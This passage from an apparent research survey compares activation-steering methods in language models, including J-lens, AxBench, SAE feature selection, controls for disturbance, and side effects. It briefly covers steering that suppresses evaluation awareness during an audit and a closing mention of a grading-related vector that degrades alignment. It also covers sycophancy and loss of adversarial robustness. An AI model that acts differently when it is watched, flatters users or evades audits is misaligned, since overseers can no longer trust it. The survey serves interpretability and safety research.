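Nanda considers the core claims replicated and finds the evidence for a shared working memory compelling. But the result on two-step questions weakens the reply to the words-only objection, since on Qwen the edit may have worked by promoting the answer. Nanda's explanation is that the questions were too easy. If the vectors for France and Paris share a general "Frenchness", a model can get from champagne to Paris without first working out the country. He says the failures on rhyme and arithmetic may be due to mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. These explanations are plausible but untested, so for now the best evidence that J-lens swaps redirect hidden reasoning comes mostly from Anthropic's own models.

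The team also found something new in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens on ambiguous sentences. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally recognized the pun. When the researchers steered against these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The model would not have said these phrases in its reply, so this is some evidence against the objection. But the team chose the prompts by hand, with two per category, and Nanda cautions that it is hard to rule out that steering simply disrupted the model.

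He is more sceptical of experiments where the model writes a long response, including one that removed signs of evaluation awareness during an audit. If steering stops a model from writing that it is being tested, that sentence is missing from its context, and this alone may change what it does next.

### Errors matter more for steering than for reading

Nanda expects J-lens vectors to be noisy approximations of the model's own directions, and warns that the errors probably do more harm in an intervention than in a reading. Suppose the true direction of a concept is (1, 0), the J-lens vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (5, 0). The reading is 4 instead of 5, still high enough to detect the concept.

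Ablation subtracts 4 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (1.8, −2.4). More than a third of the concept remains, and the second number, which is unrelated to the concept, has changed by 2.4. Subtracting 6.25 times the vector would remove the whole concept but push the second number to −3.75. The Qwen experiments fit this pattern, since ablating the Chinese phrases was largely ineffective and the team had to steer against them instead.

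A better estimate of the direction reduces both problems. In tests on Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating J-lens vectors on two-step questions changed the output about twice as much (by KL divergence) as ablating the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors. Swaps with J-lens vectors also changed the answer more often. Correcting for later layers improves token-anchored directions for steering as well as reading, though neither test measured side effects on unrelated text.

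### Does size explain the failure on GPT-2?

In the failed replication on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's top next token at every layer tested. GPT-2 is far smaller than Qwen 3.6 27B, so the replication may have failed because the method needs a large model. Murphy and Brostow's results count against a simple version of this explanation. J-lens vectors reliably promoted their own words even in their smallest models, which had 410 million parameters, only slightly more than GPT-2 medium's 355 million.

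The choice of test is a better explanation for the main result, since the Jacobian lens predicts the next token poorly even in Sonnet 4.5. However, the GPT-2 replication also tested predictions up to five tokens ahead, which should suit a lens that averages over later positions, and the Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens. The fitting procedure also matters, since leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the ranking of the correct token in early layers about twentyfold, although the logit lens remained ahead. Nanda's team left out the first four positions on Qwen because activations there were unusually large.

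Model size may still matter for hidden concepts, because a model that can't answer two-step questions without writing out the steps has no hidden intermediate answer for a lens to find. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space changes with size. A fair test on GPT-2 would start with two-step questions it can answer without writing out the steps, check whether the lens shows the hidden concept, and then swap that concept for another.

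## Steering methods compared on the same tasks

Splitting a concept vector shows which part of it produces the steering effect, but a team choosing a method needs to know how different kinds of whole vectors perform on the same task. Researchers have run such comparisons since 2024, and their rankings disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defined success, which layers it edited and how strongly it steered the model.

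### Making a model mention coffee

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, fitted several methods into one procedure. An encoder turns an activation into readable quantities, such as token scores or SAE feature values. The researcher raises one of them, and a decoder turns the result back into an activation. An SAE already has a decoder. For the logit lens, Bhalla and colleagues used the pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix. If that inverse is exact, raising the score of a token with row w moves the activation along

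(W_Uᵀ W_U)⁻¹ w

This is nearly the steering vector that Park and colleagues derived. Apart from scale, the only difference is that they subtract the average row before computing the matrix. Probes and mean differences need no decoder, so the researchers added them directly to the activation.

The task was to make four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, mention one of ten words or phrases, like "coffee", "yoga" or "San Francisco". The 210 prompts were open-ended, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". An edit succeeded if the word or phrase appeared in the next 30 tokens.

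At equal edit sizes, the logit lens and the tuned lens generally succeeded most often. They reached success rates of about 50% and 60% while the text stayed within one standard deviation of its normal coherence. SAE features, probes and mean differences needed much larger edits. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these five methods.

This scoring favors the lenses, because a lens edit raises the score of the same word that the researchers counted. The other methods had separate problems. A feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes promoted the word "beans" rather than "coffee". The probes classified every test sentence correctly but steered poorly, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to accidental cues in the 200 sentence pairs.

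No method of editing activations worked consistently on three broader concepts: religious references, gendered language and writing in French. For religion, the logit lens needed a hand-picked list of ten words, including "Christ", "Allah" and "holy". It could not be applied to French because no short list of tokens represents a language.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) made a much larger comparison and ranked methods separately for detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2-2B and two in Gemma 2-9B. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary responses.

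The detection test included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while the researchers steered it towards the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer full of the concept gets 0 if it ignores the instruction. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

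| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection accuracy | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
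| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the mean difference were equally good detectors, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. Choosing SAE features by detection accuracy greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Both results are consistent with the mathematics of reading and steering.

On AxBench's detection test, a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. High scores on this test therefore mostly reflect how well a method recognizes typical vocabulary. AxBench also left out token-anchored directions, so it compares data-derived methods only with each other and with prompting.

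Representation methods have since narrowed the gap with prompting, but they still trailed it on AxBench in July 2025, according to *On representation steering* (2025), a Stanford NLP post by the benchmark's lead author. They also save little computation, since even a 400-token instruction adds well under 1% once a conversation reaches a few thousand tokens. According to the post, the case for steering is stronger when a team wants to suppress a concept, because a user can persuade a model to ignore an instruction. Vectors trained with a newer method, RePS, resisted the jailbreaks that defeated suppression prompts.

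### Choosing SAE features by their effect

SAE researchers replied that AxBench had picked the wrong features, because a feature's label may not describe its effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed measuring the effect directly. They apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder column and take its top 20 tokens. They then amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever of those tokens ranks highest. The output score is the increase in

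(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

Computing it takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept, so the selection is token-anchored even though the feature is data-derived.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features that respond to a word were common in the first half of the model, while features that promote a word were common in the last third, and few features did both.

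Arad and colleagues then reran the steering test on Gemma 2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The other methods' scores are from the AxBench paper.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
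| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing the first row with the third. Within the rerun, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The rest of the gain appeared before filtering, perhaps because the rerun used different instructions or the judge's ratings vary. A rerun might have raised the mean difference's score by as much.

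Filtering also removes the concepts whose features steer badly, while the other methods' averages include every concept. The experiment is good evidence that the output score identifies features that steer, but it doesn't show that SAEs can steer towards any concept a team might need.

Later work also tests features before using them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a procedure that first picks the 300 features that are active much more often on task prompts than on neutral ones. It then fixes each feature at a set value and discards those that barely change the output probabilities. This test is looser than the output score because a feature can pass by changing those probabilities in any direction.

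AxBench steered with one feature per concept, which is a disadvantage if an SAE has split the concept into several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) combined many features into one vector and compared it with the mean difference on sentiment, detoxification and handling conflicting knowledge. On Llama 2-7B, features chosen for their large difference in average value steered sentiment successfully 60% of the time, compared with 45% for the mean difference and 38% without steering. On Gemma 2-2B, they beat the mean difference on sentiment by only four points, and the mean difference did slightly better on conflicting knowledge.

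The SAE vector's large gain on Llama came with a drop in fluency from 4.43 to 3.98, while the mean difference lowered it only to 4.37. The SAE vector may have done better partly because it steered the model more strongly.

Liu and colleagues also found that ranking features by how they respond to examples misses useful ones. They took the top 100 features, swapped the lower half for random picks from ranks 50 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original 100. Adding features whose vectors resemble those of the top-ranked ones raised success by up to 4.5 percentage points.

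### Token directions and mean differences by layer

Few studies compare token-anchored and data-derived directions using vectors of equal length. *AutoLexSteer* describes one such test, which steered Llama-3.1-8B from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". The data-derived vector was a mean difference computed from lists of clues like those in a guessing game, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". The token-anchored vector was the difference between the two words' input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words at the model's input.

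The mean difference scored 1.28 out of 2 and disturbed the text far less than the embedding difference, which scored 0.43. But the researchers had tuned the layer and strength for the mean difference and reused both for the embedding difference. They also applied the vectors built from input embeddings at layer 11 of 32, so the result provides little evidence about directions built from the unembedding matrix.

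Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They gave models a list of 15 tools and a request, then compared two vectors for switching the model's choice from one tool to another. The first was the difference between the two tools' average activations, taken at the end of two or three example prompts per tool. The second came from the output weights for the tools' names. The researchers gave both vectors the same length and tested them on all 210 ordered pairs of tools, layer by layer, in three models.

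Near the last layer, the token direction switched at least as many calls as the mean difference did, but in earlier layers the mean difference switched more in all three models. Wu, Wang and colleagues then removed the parts of the mean difference that lie along the tool names' output weights. After the removal, 92% to 100% of the switches remained in the layers where the mean difference had led by the most, but almost none remained at the last layer.

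The mean difference therefore works at the last layer by raising the score of the tool's name, and in the middle layers in some other way. This is compatible with the finding that the J-lens part accounts for most of a concept vector's effect, because raw output weights are in the wrong coordinates for a middle layer. J-lens vectors for the tool names would have been a stronger baseline in the middle layers, but the study did not include them.

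An edit made at the last layer, and only at the end of the prompt, is also limited to changing the first token of the answer. For example, steering a weather request towards "get_news" promotes "get", which the model was about to write anyway, so it still writes "get_weather".

### Code fences and invented entities

Galeone and colleagues found that one direction can both detect and control code fences. Adding the contrast between "{" and the fence removed fences, and the same contrast separated fenced from unfenced outputs when they used it as a detector. A mean difference between fenced and unfenced runs was nearly perpendicular to this contrast, so the two methods did not yield a shared "format direction".

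The second case was made-up answers. Asked for the capital of Norlandia, which doesn't exist, Gemma 2-2B often invents one. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. The probe may partly be detecting unfamiliar names, since the length of the name's input embedding, which is available before the first layer runs, gave 83% accuracy. But one attention head also separated obscure real entities from famous ones, so the signal doesn't come only from made-up spelling.

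Controlling the model was much harder than detecting invented entities. The mean difference between invented and real entities also detected invented ones perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. One SAE feature responded to 88% of invented entities and no real ones, but amplifying it, even to 50 times its normal strength, did not change refusals. The contrast between cautious and confident opening words worked partly. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40% and caused no refusals on 50 real questions.

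The experiment by Galeone and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that only directions from the output vocabulary had causal power, because the two kinds of vector differ in what they contrast as well as in how they were built. The mean difference contrasts invented entities with real ones, while the token directions contrast cautious or refusing words with confident or compliant ones. There is no obvious reason for a vector that means "this entity is unfamiliar" to produce a refusal in a model that usually responds to unfamiliar entities by inventing something. Galeone and colleagues also edited the last quarter of the model, where token directions did best in the tool experiment.

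Sadeghi and Becker ran a test close to the missing one. They let three models answer trivia questions or say "I don't know", then computed a mean-difference vector between questions never answered correctly in six attempts and questions answered correctly at least once. The models had declined to answer most questions in the first group, so the vector mainly contrasts declining with answering.

Adding the mean difference between examples of refusing and answering turned many uncertain wrong answers into "I don't know". The rate of "I don't know" answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random direction with the same side effect. For errors that the model repeated consistently, the rate rose by only 2 to 5 points. A mean difference can therefore promote refusal if its examples contrast refusing with answering.

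### The 15-degree rotation

The cautious-minus-confident direction detects invented entities well, and the refusing-minus-compliant direction stands for the response that the researchers want. The cosine similarity between them is 0.12, or an angle of about 83 degrees. Galeone and colleagues therefore tried a mixture:

d(θ) = cos θ × d_detect + sin θ × d_refuse⊥

d_refuse⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction. At θ = 15°, the mixture is 0.97 of the first and 0.26 of the second. This mixture was tested on 115 new questions.

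| Questions | Without steering | With the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| 30 with plausible invented facts | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| 25 easy real ones | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| 20 obscure real ones | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| 10 real ones that sound invented | 60% correct | 60% correct |

The increase in refusals is large even for groups of 30, but it is unclear whether the rotation caused it, because the new questions were never tested with the unrotated direction. The only comparison of angles used 20 invented entities. The model refused 17 at 0 degrees, 18 at 15 degrees and 16 at 90 degrees, which is no evidence for any particular angle.

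The recipe also needs retuning for each model. Gemma 2-2B needed a strength of 15 and Qwen 2.5-1.5B a strength of 5, while the larger Gemma 2-9B was hard to steer. The angle does not predict how steerable a behaviour is. Llama 3.2-1B had nearly the same angle, 78 degrees, and refused invented entities without steering.

### From the best probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker made the most carefully controlled of these comparisons. Instead of testing two fixed vectors, they built a continuous family between them:

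w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Σ is the within-class covariance and Δμ is the mean difference. When λ is near zero, the formula gives the Fisher discriminant, if Σ is invertible. As λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. The unit for λ is τ, the average variance per dimension. In the earlier example, where the Fisher discriminant was (0.06, 1.00) and the mean difference was (0.71, 0.71), setting λ = τ gives (0.36, 0.93) and λ = 10τ gives (0.65, 0.76).

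One study tested 14 directions on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. For steering, it compared the directions at equal KL divergence on neutral text.

Detection was best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. AxBench found no such gap, perhaps because its concepts were easy to recognize from vocabulary. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (ten layers, three models and two concepts).

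The loss from steering with a good probe is less certain. The table shows the steering effect at λ = τ as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. In the original runs, the texts used to compute the directions differed from the steering prompts. For example, the sentiment directions came from up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24. A second set of runs matched the texts and prompts more closely.

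| Concept and model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The probe end steered sentiment much worse with matched texts than in the original runs. The value of 1.30 for Gemma mostly reflects a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell by two thirds when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. In the original runs, some directions between the two ends beat the mean difference on sentiment by 27% to 56%, but with matched texts this advantage remained only in Qwen. The mean difference is therefore a sensible default, and an intermediate direction is worth trying if there is data to test it on.

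The comparison covers only weak steering. The divergence on neutral text was between 0.001 and 0.003, dozens of times smaller than the value Luo and colleagues hold constant. The steering optimum stayed at or above 3τ when Sadeghi and Becker read their curves at a quarter to four times that level. They measured shifts in the scores of answers or words, which may be too small to change what the model writes. They did not test token-anchored directions or SAE features.

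### Carrying directions to another model

A team that has built a good direction for one model might want to reuse it on the next. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map M from each model's activations to each other model's, using neutral text only. A steering vector is a displacement, so it moves with the map from the old model A to the new model B. A probe is a rule for scoring activations, so it needs the reverse map, transposed:

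v_B = M_(A→B) v_A
w_B = (M_(B→A))ᵀ w_A

Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because AUROC has a ceiling. On a scale without a ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79%, which was still the larger share in 9 of 12 cases.

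All twelve cases come from the same three models, and the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text. A team could reasonably transfer a detector as a starting point, but it should expect to recompute a steering vector.

### Predicting where a vector will steer

Token-anchored readings can also help with data-derived steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to forecast whether steering with a mean difference will work, and at which layer. The central measure in its Linear Accessibility Profile is the share of prompts at each layer for which the logit lens's top token is the correct answer. The other two measures estimate how much more a nonlinear probe can recover and how strongly later layers amplify small disturbances.

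Billa tested the forecast on 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each. For each set, he computed a mean difference between prompts with one answer and prompts with the other, added it, and recorded how much the probability of the target answer rose. Steering worked better on sets with a higher peak in logit-lens accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy for continents peaked at 0.70 and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77. For sets about odd and even numbers, accuracy peaked below 0.05 and steering had little effect.

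These correlations are partly due to sets with no logit-lens accuracy and no steering effect. Among sets with a peak above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two models and stayed above 0.8 on the other three. A high correlation is also more likely because the predictor and the outcome both concern the score of a single output token.

The profile was useful for choosing a layer. In four of five broader groups of prompts on Gemma 2-2B, the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy gave at least 99.7% of the best layer's effect. In the fifth, geography, it gave almost none. The tuned lens identified the best layer only for geography, probably because it tends to show answers too early, as it did on the Mars prompt. A probe's accuracy didn't help, because it exceeded 93% at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect.

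In one demonstration, adding a London-to-Paris vector at layer 22 made Gemma 2-2B place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". Adding it at layer 13, the usual middle-layer choice, had no effect. But mean-difference vectors worked well in middle layers in the tool experiment, and also for refusal in another of Billa's tests. Low logit-lens accuracy in a middle layer is therefore a poor reason to rule out steering a behaviour there. The layer-by-layer accuracy profile is most reliable for facts with one-token answers.

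*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) instead reports a predictor based on recorded activations, which measures how well the two classes separate along the mean difference. The invented entities are a counterexample, since they separated perfectly along a vector that steered in the wrong direction.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

The choice of which responses to contrast matters most. A researcher could collect questions about invented entities that Gemma 2-2B sometimes refuses and sometimes answers with an invention, and compute the mean difference in activations between the two kinds of response. The token direction would come from the words that typically open each kind. Both vectors would target refusal and differ only in how the researcher built them.

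Each method should get its own best layer and strength, chosen with the same amount of tuning on questions separate from the test questions. In a middle layer, the token direction should be a J-lens vector, which none of the studies above included. The researcher should compare the vectors at equal KL divergence on neutral text, and repeat this at several levels of divergence, because a ranking under weak steering may not hold under strong steering.

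The score should not depend on the tokens that define either vector. Judges could check whether an answer contains an invented fact, regardless of its opening words. If a filter removes a concept for one method, the researcher should remove it for all of them. The comparison also needs a prompt that simply tells the model to admit ignorance, since prompting has beaten most vectors in comparisons that included it.

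## Tests of specificity, side effects and generalization

A vector may get a higher steering score than another because it disrupts the model or acts on something that only resembles the target, and neither problem would show up in the score.

### Controls for mere disturbance

The most common control is a random vector of the same length, which tests whether any vector that long would change the behaviour. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Luo and colleagues compared 320 random vectors with a mean-difference vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear), and the cosine similarities had a standard deviation of 0.014. Even if a steering vector has a larger effect than random ones, that effect could still come from an accident of how the researcher built it.

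Shuffling the labels gives a stricter control. The researcher flips the sign of each example pair's difference with probability one half, then averages the results. This is supposed to remove the concept while keeping the texts and the method the same.

Flipping the signs of some pairs' differences often fails to produce a direction unrelated to the original. For example, three pairs with the differences (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1) have a mean of (2, 0). Flipping the middle pair gives a sum of (2, 0), which is the original direction. Flipping the last pair gives (2, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the original. No choice of signs brings the similarity closer to zero.

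In the Qwen experiment, 25% of the shuffled vectors had a similarity above 0.5 to the real one. Four of the 320 steered better than the real vector, and all four had similarities to it above 0.80. Using more pairs wouldn't lower these similarities, because the part of a shuffled vector that lies along the original direction shrinks no faster than the rest of it. Flipping exactly half of the pairs helps, because it cancels any shift that all pairs share. Luo and colleagues did this in a later test, where a vector for continuing English text in French beat every type of control in both models.

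The third control matches vectors by their KL divergence on unrelated text instead of by length. At equal divergence, the mean difference raised the Qwen score by 4.23, and one random vector in twenty raised it by more than 2.35. Among vectors drawn at random from the eight directions in which activations vary most, one in twenty raised it by more than 3.84. The mean difference raised the score more than all 320 vectors of each kind, so its direction matters, but some random vectors had much of the same effect.

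A single random vector is a poor control because it can change the result itself. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random vector lowered the rate of the targeted type of story event by about 8 percentage points at the highest strength. The real vector had much larger effects, 34 points up and 25 points down relative to the random one.

### The behaviour-capability frontier

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied all three controls to mean differences and measured how much the steering reduced the models' ability. The study covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and corrigibility, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

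For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering worked best, then found the strength with the largest gain that kept the loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj calls the trade-off between these limits and the largest gain within each one a behaviour-capability frontier. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions.

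Across 109 settings, steering changed the probability of the chosen answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction. The average gain was 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings, so tuning barely inflated the result. Each type of control produced an average gain below 0.005.

Those averages near zero are weaker evidence than they seem, because a shuffled vector is as likely to point away from the behaviour as towards it, so even strong effects would cancel out. A better measure is how often the real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls. It did so in 96% of settings when the controls were random vectors of equal length, 84% when they were random vectors of equal KL divergence, and 72.5% when they came from shuffled labels. On Llama 3.1, the figure for shuffled labels was only 53%, as one would expect if many shuffled vectors still point roughly along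 the original direction.

Raj measured the KL divergence on prompts for the other six behaviours, which share the same two-choice format. The controls might have needed different strengths if Raj had matched them on ordinary prose.

The loss of ability caused by steering was harder to control than the behaviour. Each of the 56 combinations below is one model and one behaviour, steered either up or down.

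| Limit on lost accuracy | Combinations with a usable strength | Gain and ability both held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

Under the strictest limit, the gain in behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from lost ability. Raj acknowledges that some of these failures may reflect statistical uncertainty, because a setting failed if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval crossed the limit. For example, if steering corrected 30 of 1,500 answers and made 30 others wrong, accuracy would stay the same, but the interval would still reach down to about −1 point.

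Abilities outside the three benchmarks declined more. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) fell by an average of 10 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose by 6.6%. Each mathematics test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop on their own. Still, the average drop in accuracy suggests that limiting losses on a few benchmarks doesn't prevent larger losses elsewhere.

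Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in a wider comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which tested 23 methods with 15 metrics on two Gemma models. As they raised the steering strength, expression of the target concept and side effects generally both increased. No activation-editing method produced stronger expression of the concept than prompting without also causing more side effects. Trained vectors tended to offer a better trade-off than those computed directly from activations, such as mean differences.

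### Vectors for rival ethical frameworks

A vector can pass all three controls and still affect something broader than the concept it is named after. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) propose checking for this with a competing-target test, which compares the vector with one built the same way for a rival concept.

The researchers used two rival ethical frameworks: Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. For each framework, they contrasted the model's activations under an instruction to apply it with those under a neutral instruction. They then steered three models on moral dilemmas, and a language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much it used each framework.

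Prompting for Kantian or utilitarian reasoning raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1 point. But the steering vectors moved both scores in the same way, and at the highest strength in the main test, the effects of the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. The two vectors produced identical answers in 5% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. Vectors derived from principal components or probes did no better than those derived from mean differences.

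The likely reason is that the instruction changes both whether the model applies a framework and which one it applies. Suppose the first change is (4, 0) and the second is (0, 1) for Kant and (0, −1) for utilitarianism. The vectors are then (4, 1) and (4, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.88. The part that distinguishes them makes up 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length. Xu and Sun measured 5% to 8% in the real vectors, where the shared part resembled the effect of an instruction to apply an ethical framework without naming one.

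Subtracting one vector from the other removes the part they share, but only partly solves the problem. At the vector's natural length, steering along the difference produced about 10% of the separation that prompting did, no more than a random vector produced. Larger steps raised this to between 25% and 40% before answer quality fell too far.

Weak steering partly explains the result. The main test used vectors at no more than half their natural length, and in one model most of the identical answers matched the unsteered answer. But even at up to twice their natural length, the framework vectors produced at most about a sixth of the separation that prompting did. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which have much less in common, passed the test in all three models at twice their natural length. Mean-difference vectors can therefore separate rival concepts if the examples used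 to build them do. A team with a vector for deception could use the same test to compare it with a vector for honest mistakes.

### Vectors that follow the answer letter

A mean difference can also pick up the tokens that the examples use for their answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* describes a test in which models judged whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given setting. The researchers built vectors from examples with these letters, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. Once A means "expected", the vector for "expected" should promote A if it encodes the meaning, but still promote C if it encodes the letter.

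On average across four models, steering affected the original letter more than the intended meaning under all five reassignments. With the original letters, steering changed the log-probability gap between the two relevant answers by 4.63. After reassignment, the effect on the original letters was 3.00 to 4.13, while the effect on the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3 weakened the effect but didn't remove it, so the vectors partly encoded the option's place in the sequence.

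The effect on the letters fell by 98% when the researchers built the vector from activations recorded at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options. They also isolated the part of the original vector that lies along directions to which the letters' scores are sensitive. This part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect. In the experiments that split concept vectors using the J-lens, a small part tied to output tokens also produced most of the effect.

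Other tasks and models gave different results. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the vectors followed the letter more than the meaning overall, but in Qwen they followed the meaning. On a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, they followed the meaning more under every reassignment, possibly because the researchers steered three of the four models at earlier layers on that dataset. In the first test, vectors from halfway through the model also followed the meaning more than the letter, while those from later layers followed the letter more.

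This problem probably doesn't explain Raj's average gain of 0.124. In that study, the letter that stood for the behaviour could vary between questions, so a vector that only promoted one letter would have produced little gain on average.

Multiple-choice gains may still not carry over to free text. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* also tested published vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but didn't increase refusals in written ones. Raj found much the same for refusal, with steering towards it moving the score from 2.62 to 2.51 on a 4-point scale. In both studies, steering increased sycophancy in written answers, even though the published vector hadn't increased it on multiple-choice questions. The results for hallucination conflict, as the published vector increased it in written answers, while Raj's vectors raised it slightly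 whether they steered towards or away from it.

### Spillover into other behaviours

Steering can change behaviours that nobody meant to touch, and tests of general ability don't measure this. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. Their measure of spillover, which they call entanglement, is

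entanglement = √( average of (steered score − original score)² )

where the average covers every dataset outside the targeted area. If steering changes three other scores by +6, −3 and 0 points, entanglement is √15, or about 3.9. Squaring the changes means that improvements count as much as harm.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, were among the most affected, with some scores worsening by as much as 76%. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, so a team that tested only reasoning would have found little wrong. However, this study used multiple-choice tests, which may understate the damage to reasoning, since Raj reported losses on written mathematics.

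The direction of the spillover was hard to predict. Steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Siu and colleagues screened candidate vectors by their KL divergence on ordinary instructions, which reduced these shifts but didn't prevent them. Low divergence on ordinary instructions is therefore weak evidence that steering leaves other behaviours unchanged.

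The balance between intended effect and spillover can also depend on how a vector is applied. Two of the methods in *SteeringSafety* use mean differences. One ablates the direction throughout the model, and the other adds it at a single layer. When the target was bias, the ratio of intended effect to spillover ranged from 5.2 to 6.8 for ablation and from −0.4 to 4.1 for addition. (A negative ratio means that the target got worse.) The methods also used different prompt formats, so ablation may not explain the whole gap.

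Some side effects appear only in adversarial tests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests can preserve its general abilities but make it less robust to adversarial prompts.

### Steering towards "automated grading"

The post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes side effects of a vector that looks harmless. The vector comes from 270 pairs of prompts written for Qwen3.6-27B. In each pair, one prompt said that a script would verify the answer and the other said that a human would evaluate it, so the mean difference should represent who does the grading.

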